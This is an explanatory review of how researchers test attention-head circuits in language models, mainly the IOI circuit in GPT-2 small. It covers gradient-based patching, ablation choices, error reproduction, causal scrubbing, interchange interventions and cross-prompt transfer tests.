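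Wang and colleagues couldn't use faithfulness alone to judge whether they had found every relevant head. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than their own circuit. So they also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the results. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should stay similar. They stayed similar when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or whole groups. But a search for the heads whose removal would create the largest gap found sets that left the circuit and model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. Something outside the circuit must therefore matter for IOI, at least when parts of the circuit are missing.

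### Estimating patches with gradients

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Automated methods usually score each connection, or edge, from one component to another. By Hanna and colleagues' count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and patching each one separately on many prompts is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used gradients to estimate all the effects at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score

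$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of a loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$ on the clean prompt $x$. The loss can be the negative of the logit difference. For each pair of prompts, the method needs only two forward passes through the model and one backward pass to score every edge.

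EAP assumes that the loss keeps changing at the rate measured on the clean prompt. Suppose an edge carries a single number $z$, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is $-3\min(z, 1)$. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from −3 to 0. But the gradient at $z = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives this important edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues addressed this problem with EAP-IG, where "IG" stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over $n$ blends of the two prompts' token embeddings:

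$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\right)$$

They used five blends. In the example, if $z$ changes in equal steps, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are −3, −3, 0, 0 and 0, which average −1.2. The score is then (0 − 2) × (−1.2) = 2.4, fairly close to the true effect of 3.

Both methods are approximations. When Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching in a four-layer model, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects, though EAP still did well at recovering edges from circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues tested the faithfulness of circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed an essential edge from the token embeddings to the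 first feed-forward block, which EAP-IG found. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8. A head's absence from a gradient-based circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

Hanna and colleagues also warned against judging circuits by how many components they share. Finding many of the same heads in two circuits doesn't establish that either circuit can do the other's task. One of their tasks was to name the country of a capital city, and another was to name the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits for these tasks had a node overlap of 0.58, where 1 means identical sets of heads and feed-forward blocks. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit's faithfulness on categories was only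 0.2.

### The same circuit with different scores

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the method. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score considerably. When they ablated edges at specific token positions, which they thought best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median score was well over 100% of the full model's logit difference. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with ones from another prompt instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position.

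Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Consider two invented prompts:

| | Full model | Circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |

The circuit recovers 2.0/2.25 = 89% of the model's logit difference if we average the logit differences before dividing, but 137.5% if we calculate a percentage for each prompt and average those. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. They also found that the share recovered varied greatly between prompts, with some values in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit resembled the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

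Some of these choices have a right answer. For instance, if a circuit consists of edges at specific positions, researchers should ablate edges at specific positions. But Miller and colleagues argue that other choices change what the circuit has to do. Their example is a tiny transformer that computes the proportion of "x" characters so far in a string. Its designers had compiled a known program into the weights, so its workings were known. One edge carried only information about position, which is the same for every string of a given length. Setting that edge to zero destroyed information the program needed, whereas replacing its value with one from another string changed nothing. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task.

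The claim that "head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit" is incomplete without the ablation method. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over sentences that contain three names gives the circuit the information that a name should come next. If those activations were replaced with zeros instead, the circuit would need to include heads that compute this information.

### Circuits from resampled data

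Circuits can also change when the researcher uses different examples of the same task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one, with replacement, so that each new dataset repeated some prompts and omitted others. They then ran the whole search on each, using EAP-IG, and compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index:

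$$J = \frac{\text{number of edges in both circuits}}{\text{number of edges in either circuit}}$$

For example, two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128 = 0.56. Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 0.56 across three models and three tasks, including IOI. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP it was often larger than the mean. Any method that keeps only the edges above some threshold then produces different circuits when these averages change slightly. The method's settings also affect the circuit. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, two ways of running EAP-IG on a task about years produced circuits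 with an index of only 0.086.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Some published circuits may be more stable than the ones they tested, many of which were poor circuits. On average, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time. The index also treats all edges as equally important, so it could be low even if the most important edges stay the same. For a claim about one head, a more useful figure would be the share of resampled circuits in which the head appears with the same connections.

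### Do circuits reproduce a model's errors?

Most tests of circuits use tasks that the model does well, so a circuit can score highly even if it solves the task differently from the model. For example, the rule "choose the name that occurs once" contains nothing from GPT-2 small, but it would match every right answer the model gives on IOI and none of its wrong answers. Checking a circuit against the model's errors therefore helps show whether the circuit explains the model or only solves the task.

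Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, used this idea to test existing circuits. They generated 100,000 IOI prompts and counted the model as wrong when it gave the repeated name a higher logit than the other name. This happened on 884 prompts. They ran each circuit on these errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model had answered correctly, and measured how often the circuit and the model chose the same name.

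With averages in place of the omitted components, the circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's right answers but far fewer of its errors:

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 | 11.4% |

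ACDC removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes without them, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. In this study, both methods and a third, EAP-IG, were set up to match the model's full output probabilities, without using the correct answers. Even so, most of their circuits gave correct answers where the model made errors. EAP-IG reproduced the most errors, but its circuit kept a fifth of the model's edges.

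The results again depended on the ablation method. When Zhang and colleagues used activations from another prompt, the 26-head circuit reproduced 40.6% of errors, but it matched fewer of the right answers (91.2%) and its faithfulness fell to 0.644.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit reproduces fewer of the model's errors because most of them were narrow choices that any small disturbance could reverse. They paired each error with a right answer that the model had chosen by about the same margin. The 26-head circuit still agreed with 94.9% of these right answers and only 14.8% of the errors, so narrow margins can't explain the gap on IOI. Narrow margins explain more of the gap on other tasks. For one Llama circuit on multiple-choice science questions, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after this pairing, below the 54.9% for errors.

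The rarity of errors during the search doesn't seem to fully explain why circuits match them less often than right answers. In a Gemma model that got 38% of the science questions wrong during the search, a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of right answers and 54.4% of errors. On IOI, giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

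### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then searched all 144 heads at various positions for what the 26-head circuit had left out, and added 63 combinations of head and position to it. On 26,000 new prompts, the model made 225 errors. The additions raised the share of these errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

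Random additions of a similar kind, tried in case any 63 combinations would have helped, reproduced between 17% and 41% of errors. Raising the logit of the repeated name by a fixed amount reproduced 20%. The chosen additions therefore captured something specific about when the model goes wrong. The expanded circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but, because right answers are much more common, it also lost 106 of those. Its overall agreement with the model barely changed, so that score alone would have hidden almost all of the improvement on errors.

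The added heads also helped explain particular mistakes. In a sentence about Sara and Courtney that ends "Courtney gave a bone to", the model wrongly ranks "Courtney" above "Sara". Some of the added heads carry information about the object, here "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The name movers then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues patched only this changed signal into the original circuit, it reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Replacing the object's information with that from "snack" restored the right answer in 107 of the 137 cases. Zhang and colleagues don't know what about the objects causes the errors.

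In some other errors, five heads in the first layer changed the representation of the right name, making the name movers less likely to attend to it. Patching the altered keys at that name into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These results support the claim that head 9.9 copies names, but not the claim that it copies the name that occurs once. The same head can help produce the wrong answer when its query or keys change. It is better described as copying whichever name its query selects, which depends partly on heads that the original circuit omitted.

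Reproducing errors does not prove that the mechanism is right. Zhang and colleagues chose the additions partly because these reproduced errors in the training prompts, and a different set might reproduce them equally well. They regard the test as necessary but not sufficient, and they traced errors in only one circuit.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed account of how a circuit works, including which information each part uses. Researchers first rewrite the model's computation so that every route they want to distinguish appears separately, without changing the output. They then replace every activation that should be irrelevant under their hypothesis with one from another input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

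Researchers applied this to two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no feed-forward blocks. They tested it on ordinary text at tokens after which copying from earlier in the text is often useful. The model's loss was 0.160. When the two heads received a different text from the rest of the model, it rose to 0.213. The researchers measured how much of this increase a hypothesis could avoid:

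$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

If the scrubbed model had a loss of 0.194, for example, the hypothesis would recover 0.019/0.053 = 36%.

They started with the standard account of induction, in which a previous-token head in the first layer records each token at the next position and the induction head uses these records to find what to copy. On this account, the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens themselves, and its keys depend only on the previous-token head. The researchers tested each of these parts separately and then all together, and refined the account in several stages:

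| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus information from the last three tokens in queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus a better description of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

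The standard account was therefore roughly right about what the heads copy, but it left out much of what determines where they attend. Besides matching a single token, the heads used the tokens before it and information that reached them through several first-layer heads. A simple test with repeated tokens could correctly identify them as induction heads without revealing these additional inputs.

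A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. The score reached 91% when the previous-token head and the three heads that attend to copies were allowed to run normally, but this made the hypothesis less specific about what those heads do. A hypothesis that every part of the model matters would score 100% without explaining how the model works. Scores are therefore most useful for comparing hypotheses that are about equally specific.

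### Tracing a rule through a small transformer

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) made some of the best-supported head-level claims so far in *Circuit explained*. They studied compositional generalisation, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Their model had an encoder that processes the prompt and a decoder that generates the answer. Each had two layers, with eight heads per layer.

Each prompt defines symbols that stand for colours and functions that rearrange them. If A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink", then S outputs the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again. The answer to "A S B" is therefore "blue red blue". The model answered 94% of new problems correctly.

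Using path patching, including a version that follows a chain of several heads, Tang and colleagues assigned a role to each of six heads:

1. In the definition of S, two retrieval heads connect each colour with its symbol and with S. From the positions of these symbols, the model can work out that the first "pink" came from the third symbol.
2. The question-broadcast head connects the symbols in the definitions with their copies in the question, which records that B is now third.
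3. The primitive-pairing head passes this position from B to "blue".
4. As the model generates its answer, the scanner head reads the colours in the definition of S in order and picks up the position that each came from.
5. The output head looks for the colour whose position in the question matches, here "blue", and copies it.

They used two kinds of ablation to find these heads. Keeping only one earlier head intact shows which heads can supply some information by themselves, even if others also supply it. Removing only one head shows which heads are needed when information from several has to be combined. Only the second method found the two retrieval heads, because neither is enough alone.

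The strongest evidence came from predicting a specific wrong answer. If the output head matches positions, swapping the position information of A and B should make it attend to "red" where it would have attended to "blue", and vice versa. Tang and colleagues made this swap in the values of the question-broadcast head and kept the output head's queries fixed. The output head's attention moved to the predicted colours, and the model's logits shifted in the same direction. Shuffling positions at random had no such systematic effect. These results rule out the possibility that the swap merely disrupted the model, which a drop in accuracy alone could not do.

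Tang and colleagues also trained a second model, with three layers in each half and four heads per layer, on longer problems. They found the same roles, so the roles weren't an accident of a single training run. However, one head now performed both the primitive-pairing role and one of the retrieval roles.

The analysis was easier because the model learned only one narrow task, so its heads were less likely to acquire the unrelated uses that heads in large language models often have. Even so, the swap reduced accuracy only from 94% to 76%, partly because two other heads also copied colours to the output. Removing any single head made little difference. The evidence supports the claim that the output head matches positions and copies colours, but not that the model needs this head to do so. The model also did not learn a general notion of a function. Its performance fell to chance when Tang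 and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front of the question, changing "A S B" to "S A B".

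## Moving a head's activation into another prompt

If a head's activation represents the instruction "add", inserting it into a subtraction prompt should make the model add instead. For example, the answer to "What time is it 2 hours after 5:00?" is 7:00, and the answer to "What time is it 2 hours before 5:00?" is 3:00. Inserting the head's activation from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer 7:00. Most activation patching experiments test only whether replacing a head's activation affects the answer. Here the claim about the head predicts a particular new answer, so it can be wrong even if the head affects the answer.

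### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) developed a general framework for such tests. Researchers first write their hypothesis as a causal model, which consists of a few variables and rules for computing each from the others. They then choose the part of the network that supposedly holds each variable. In an interchange intervention, they patch that part's activation from a source prompt into a base prompt and check whether the answer changes as the causal model predicts.

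For the IOI task, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, used a causal model with one intermediate variable, $P$, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The output is the name in the other position. For example:

- Base prompt: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". $P$ is "second" and the answer is "Mary".
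- Source prompt: "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to". $P$ is "first" and the answer is "Tom".

Setting $P$ to "first" in the base prompt makes the causal model output the second name, "John". The network matches the causal model if it also answers "John" after the corresponding patch. "John" isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the patch can't have worked by carrying over the source prompt's answer.

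Let $N$ be the network, $M$ the causal model, $b$ the base prompt, $s$ the source prompt and $h$ the activation that supposedly holds $P$. The prediction is

$$N(b;\; h := h(s)) = M(b;\; P := P(s))$$

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) counts a causal model as an abstraction of a network if aligned interventions have the same effect on both for every pair of prompts. In practice, researchers sample pairs and report the percentage for which the effects match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

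Wu and colleagues measured this for $P$ in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction in an activation so that swapping the value along it changes the model's answers as predicted. At the final token, accuracy was about 70% for the residual stream after layer 8, 48% for the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and 0% for each head alone. Leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10 lowered accuracy the most, which fits their role as S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit, but these two heads together scored below 20%. Head 9.9 also scored 0% when they tested whether its activation alone could carry the right name into another prompt.

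A head that scores 0% may still carry relevant information, because a patch counts only if it changes the model's answer. If the logit difference between two names is 3.0 and patching a head lowers it to 1.5, the model still prefers the same name. A score of 0% counts against the claim that head 9.9 determines the answer by itself, but it is compatible with the claim that the head copies names alongside other heads.

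### Four kinds of evidence

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether heads that pass the usual tests also pass a transfer test. The study used instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used five families of 25 prompts each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. A sixth family, factual questions, served as a control.

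To find candidate heads, Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the right answer fell. A head's selectivity was the damage to one family minus the largest damage to any other, and the five most selective heads formed a set. The study then distinguished four properties:

| Property | What the experiment has to show |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablation damages one family of prompts much more than the others |
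| Decodability | A probe can read the family or the operation from the activation |
| Ablation reversal | Restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage |
| Cross-prompt transfer | The activation makes the model perform the source prompt's operation on a different prompt |

A transfer experiment needs controls because the two prompts about 5:00 share their numbers, so 7:00 is both the answer to the first prompt and the answer addition would give on the second. A patch that carried "7:00", or a mixture of information about the first prompt, could raise the score of 7:00 without transferring addition.

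A same-computation control takes the activation from a prompt that has the same operation as the target but differs in other ways. If this patch has as much effect as the patch being tested, the effect isn't specific to the operation. A same-answer control uses a prompt with a different operation but the same answer, and a random control applies a meaningless change of the same size. Quirke also required the model's top answer to change, since a small shift in probability shows only that the patch had some influence.

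### Time arithmetic in Qwen

Qwen's heads for clock times looked like good candidates. The most selective was head 0.0, in the first layer.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Damage to time prompts from ablating all five heads | 1.875 nats |
| Largest damage to another family | 0.486 nats |
| Share of damage repaired by restoring head 0.0 at prompt positions | 0.82 |
| Share repaired by restoring it at answer positions | 0.06 |
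| Rise in source answer after moving head 0.0 from addition to subtraction | 1.209 nats |
| Rise in the same-computation control | 1.338 nats |

Ablating the five heads typically made the right answer about 6.5 times less probable ($e^{1.875} \approx 6.5$). Restoring head 0.0's activation while the model processed the prompt undid most of the damage from ablating that head. Moving the activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt made the source answer about 3.4 times as probable. This increase doesn't show that addition was partly transferred, because the effect was slightly larger when both prompts asked for the same operation, and impossible answers and answers in the wrong format also became more probable.

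Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad information about the source prompt. This is plausible because a first-layer head works directly on the token vectors, so replacing its output throughout the prompt probably gives later layers a mixture of information from both prompts.

Moving other heads' activations into another prompt had almost no effect. In Mistral, restoring head 25.12 fully repaired the damage from ablating it on date prompts, but moving its activation raised the source answer by only 0.001 nats and changed no top answers. In Llama, restoring head 8.11 repaired up to 95% of the damage on comparisons, but moving its activation lowered the source answer by 0.21 nats.

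Qwen's main arithmetic head, 23.12, had a different role. Restoring it at answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at prompt positions repaired only 2%. The head seems to support the right answer once the model has started answering. Its role was not specific to arithmetic, since ablating it caused about as many wrong answers in another task family, mostly on clock times.

### What a failed transfer can mean

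Only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and family received the full transfer test with matched controls. It is also unclear whether the test would have detected a portable operation in one of these heads. Quirke used a function vector as a positive control. The vector raised the success rate on comparisons from 26.7% to 80% when the target prompt left the task open, but the rate stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison.

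A second positive control used small transformers trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact representation of the operation in the residual stream. Changing it made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random change. So the method can override an explicit instruction in at least one small model, but this doesn't show that it could do so through a single head in a large one.

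A head could hold "add" and still fail to change the model's answer, because the target prompt still contains the word "before" and other heads can read it. If five heads each represent the operation and a researcher changes one, the other four still represent subtraction.

A head can contribute to a model's answer without storing an operation that would work in another prompt. The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit record "John" at the following word. The circuit uses that record, but moving it to another sentence wouldn't transfer the rule "find the repeated name". Quirke accepts that the heads are causes of the model's answers. A failed transfer is evidence against a label such as "the head that selects addition", but is little evidence against "a head that keeps track of the prompt".

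Which activation to move, and what result to expect, therefore depend on the claim being tested. If head 9.9 copies whichever name its query selects, moving its output should carry over the name it copied in the original prompt, while moving its query should change which of the target prompt's names it copies. The claim gives no reason to expect either patch to transfer the whole IOI strategy.

### Heads that do pass a transfer test

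Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose queries encode a request such as "find the fruit". When a prompt contains a list of objects followed by a request for the fruit, these filter heads attend from the last token to the fruit. The researchers saved the heads' queries from such a prompt and inserted them into another prompt, which had a different list and a request for a vehicle. The heads then attended to the fruit in the new list.

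The two lists had no items in common, and the expected answer differed from the normal answer to either prompt, so copying the source answer could not produce it. Changing one head often had too little effect because other heads counteracted it, so Sen Sharma and colleagues trained a mask to select 79 heads, under 2% of the model's total. When they moved the queries of all 79, the model chose the expected item 86.3% of the time. It still did so about 80% of the time when nothing in the source list matched the request, so there was no source answer to carry over.

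The heads were identified using categories of object, but they also scored 83.6% on finding people by profession. They scored only 4.1% on finding words that rhyme, so they seem to filter by meaning. Blocking their access to the list reduced accuracy on the original task to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when random heads were blocked.

But transfer fell almost to zero when the question came before the list. In that order, the model can mark each item as a match or not while reading it. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the items' activations so that only an unrelated item was marked as a match, and the model chose that item. The filter heads therefore encode the question in a form that works in other prompts, but the model relies on them mainly when the question comes after the list.

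Transfer also works for more abstract rules. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Google's Gemma 2-2B examples of three arbitrary tokens that followed either the pattern ABA or ABB. Wessel then copied the outputs of 16 of the model's 208 heads into a prompt that contained only a new A and B. The model almost never continued this prompt with A on its own, but it did so 56% of the time with outputs from ABA examples. With outputs from ABB examples, it continued with B 73% of the time. Copying the outputs of random heads had almost no effect.

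In this experiment, the source prompts ended with the same two tokens as the target, so some heads' activations might have carried the answer. To check, Wessel used source prompts with entirely different tokens and moved only the activations of the seven heads that seemed to represent the rule. This kept 73% of those heads' effect on the ABA rule in Gemma, and nearly all of it in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the target prompt specified no rule, so the patch didn't have to override one. Quirke's function vector worked under the same condition.

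### The subspace illusion

A successful patch can be misleading too. Since an activation may hold several kinds of information, researchers often move only its value along one direction $v$, a vector of length 1, and leave the rest alone. If $h$ is the activation on the target prompt and $h'$ the one on the source prompt, the patched activation is

$$h + \big((h' - h)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit never affects the output, and the second could but is always zero, so only the third carries the input to the output.

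We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the output for an input of 5 without changing the third unit, which normally determines the output. Along $v$, the inputs differ only because of the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive.

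They found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name at the final token. They searched first in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which contributes little to the IOI task, and then in the residual stream after that layer. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

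| Part replaced | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, minus the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks, so they don't reject this kind of patching altogether.

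Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, replied that these results are facts about the geometry of activations and that "illusion" is the wrong word. They argued that testing by removing the ignored part would also rule out the third hidden unit in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the input. They calculated that, with that part removed, the patch from 5 into 1 would give only 1.8.

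But that figure arises because the remaining part of the direction has length less than 1. Patching along it at length 1 gives 5, as does the same procedure for the supposedly illusory direction. Only one direction in the hidden layer affects this network's output, so the test can't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small network, since choosing different axes for the hidden layer would reverse the two directions' roles.

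The evidence from GPT-2 is more informative. Wu and colleagues point out that the feed-forward patch changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component rarely changes an answer alone, and that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large. By either measure, replacing the whole activation didn't move the model towards the wrong name. This is good evidence that the block's normal output doesn't signal which position to avoid, although opposing effects could in principle cancel out.

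Moving a head's entire output avoids choosing a misleading direction within it, but can still create an unnatural combination of head outputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce activations unlike those the model normally has. If one head's output comes from an addition prompt and all the others come from a subtraction prompt, later layers receive a sum that may never occur on real text. This is harmless if the unusual part of the sum doesn't affect what those layers compute, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive.

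### Causing an answer and encoding a concept

A head that passes a transfer test between prompts of the same format may fail when the formats differ. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each relation through examples in English, examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

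They gave every head two scores. The first, the function-vector score, comes from patching. The second measures how consistently a head represents a relation. To calculate it, they computed the similarity between the head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then correlated it with whether the two prompts shared a relation. A head does well on the second score if its outputs for English and French antonyms are similar, while those for English antonyms and English plurals differ.

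The two scores selected mostly different heads. Among the top 20 on each, the number in common was between zero and four, depending on the model. To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English–French translation, then added the heads' average activations on antonym prompts. For the word "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. These tokens gained the most probability:

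| Format of the source prompts | Function-vector heads | Concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function-vector heads carried the format as well as the relation, so "represents antonyms" is too broad a label for them. The concept heads carried the relation with less of the format. When the mixed prompts used Spanish words, activations from English antonyms still led the model towards Spanish antonyms.

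However, the concept heads had very little effect when the prompt contained no examples. In the same Llama model, patching between formats never placed any of the top five concept heads among the five most influential heads, but it always placed at least one of the top function-vector heads there. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that function-vector heads can start a task, while concept heads can only strengthen one already present.

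Ablation shows a larger role for the concept heads than patching did. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models completing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next element is B. Removing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. For concept heads, the largest extra loss was 20.7 points. This study used different tasks from the earlier one. It also measured the effect of removing many heads together, whereas patching measured what one head could restore by itself.

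## Changing the prompts after a circuit has been found

Researchers usually search for a circuit on one set of prompts and test it on more prompts of the same kind. If a claim about a head describes the model and not only those prompts, it should still hold when the wording of the task changes. The most informative new prompts are those on which the circuit's proposed strategy should fail.

### Repeating both names

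The proposed rule for IOI, to discard every repeated name and output the one that is left, gives no answer if both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested GPT-2 small on three kinds of prompt:

- Original: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Both names twice: the same prompt with "Mary was happy" inserted after the opening clause
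- Right name three times: the same again, with "Mary sat on a bench" inserted as well

If "Mary" occurs three times in a prompt, a model that suppresses the most frequent name should answer "John". Nainani and colleagues generated 200 prompts of each kind and ran both the full model and the 26-head circuit on them. Their faithfulness score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's.

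| Prompts | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

GPT-2 small still tends to prefer the right name. Its average logit difference of 2.118 corresponds to "Mary" getting about 89% of the two names' combined probability, but the model gets many individual prompts wrong. On similar prompts in Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, it was right 68.4% of the time, compared with about 99% on ordinary IOI prompts. Two larger models in the same study were almost always right on both kinds of prompt.

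GPT-2 small therefore doesn't discard every repeated name. The rival rule, choosing the person who is not the subject of the last clause, gives "Mary" on all three kinds of prompt, but it doesn't explain why the model's preference for "Mary" weakens with each repetition of that name. Repeating "Mary" seems to make the model less likely to choose it, though the effect is smaller than for "John". These prompts also can't show whether the model rejects "John" because he is the subject of the last clause or because "John" is the most recent repeated name.

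The circuit did better than the model, which is a problem because the circuit is meant to explain what the model does. When "Mary" occurred three times, the model's logit difference fell by almost two-thirds, while the circuit's hardly changed. Faithfulness can rise simply because the model's logit difference gets smaller, but the absolute gap between circuit and model also grew, from 0.37 to 0.60 to 1.95. If Nainani and colleagues had checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer, it would have seemed to generalise perfectly.

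### How the ablation supplied the answer

The circuit succeeded because the faithfulness test also ablates its heads at positions where the circuit doesn't include them. In the original prompts, only the name in the last clause is a repeat, so the circuit includes the heads that detect repetition only at that name. When both names occur twice, the test works as follows:

1. In the full model, the duplicate-token and induction heads respond both to the second "Mary" and to the second "John".
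2. The test keeps their response at the second "John" but replaces their response at the second "Mary" with an average.
3. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive the signal that "John" is a repeat, but not the signal that "Mary" is one.
4. They steer the name movers away from "John".
5. The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it.

The ablation always removes the evidence against the right name and keeps the evidence against the wrong one. The circuit would pass this test even if the model could not choose between two repeated names. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject. S2 hacking can't happen on the original prompts because they contain only one repeated name.

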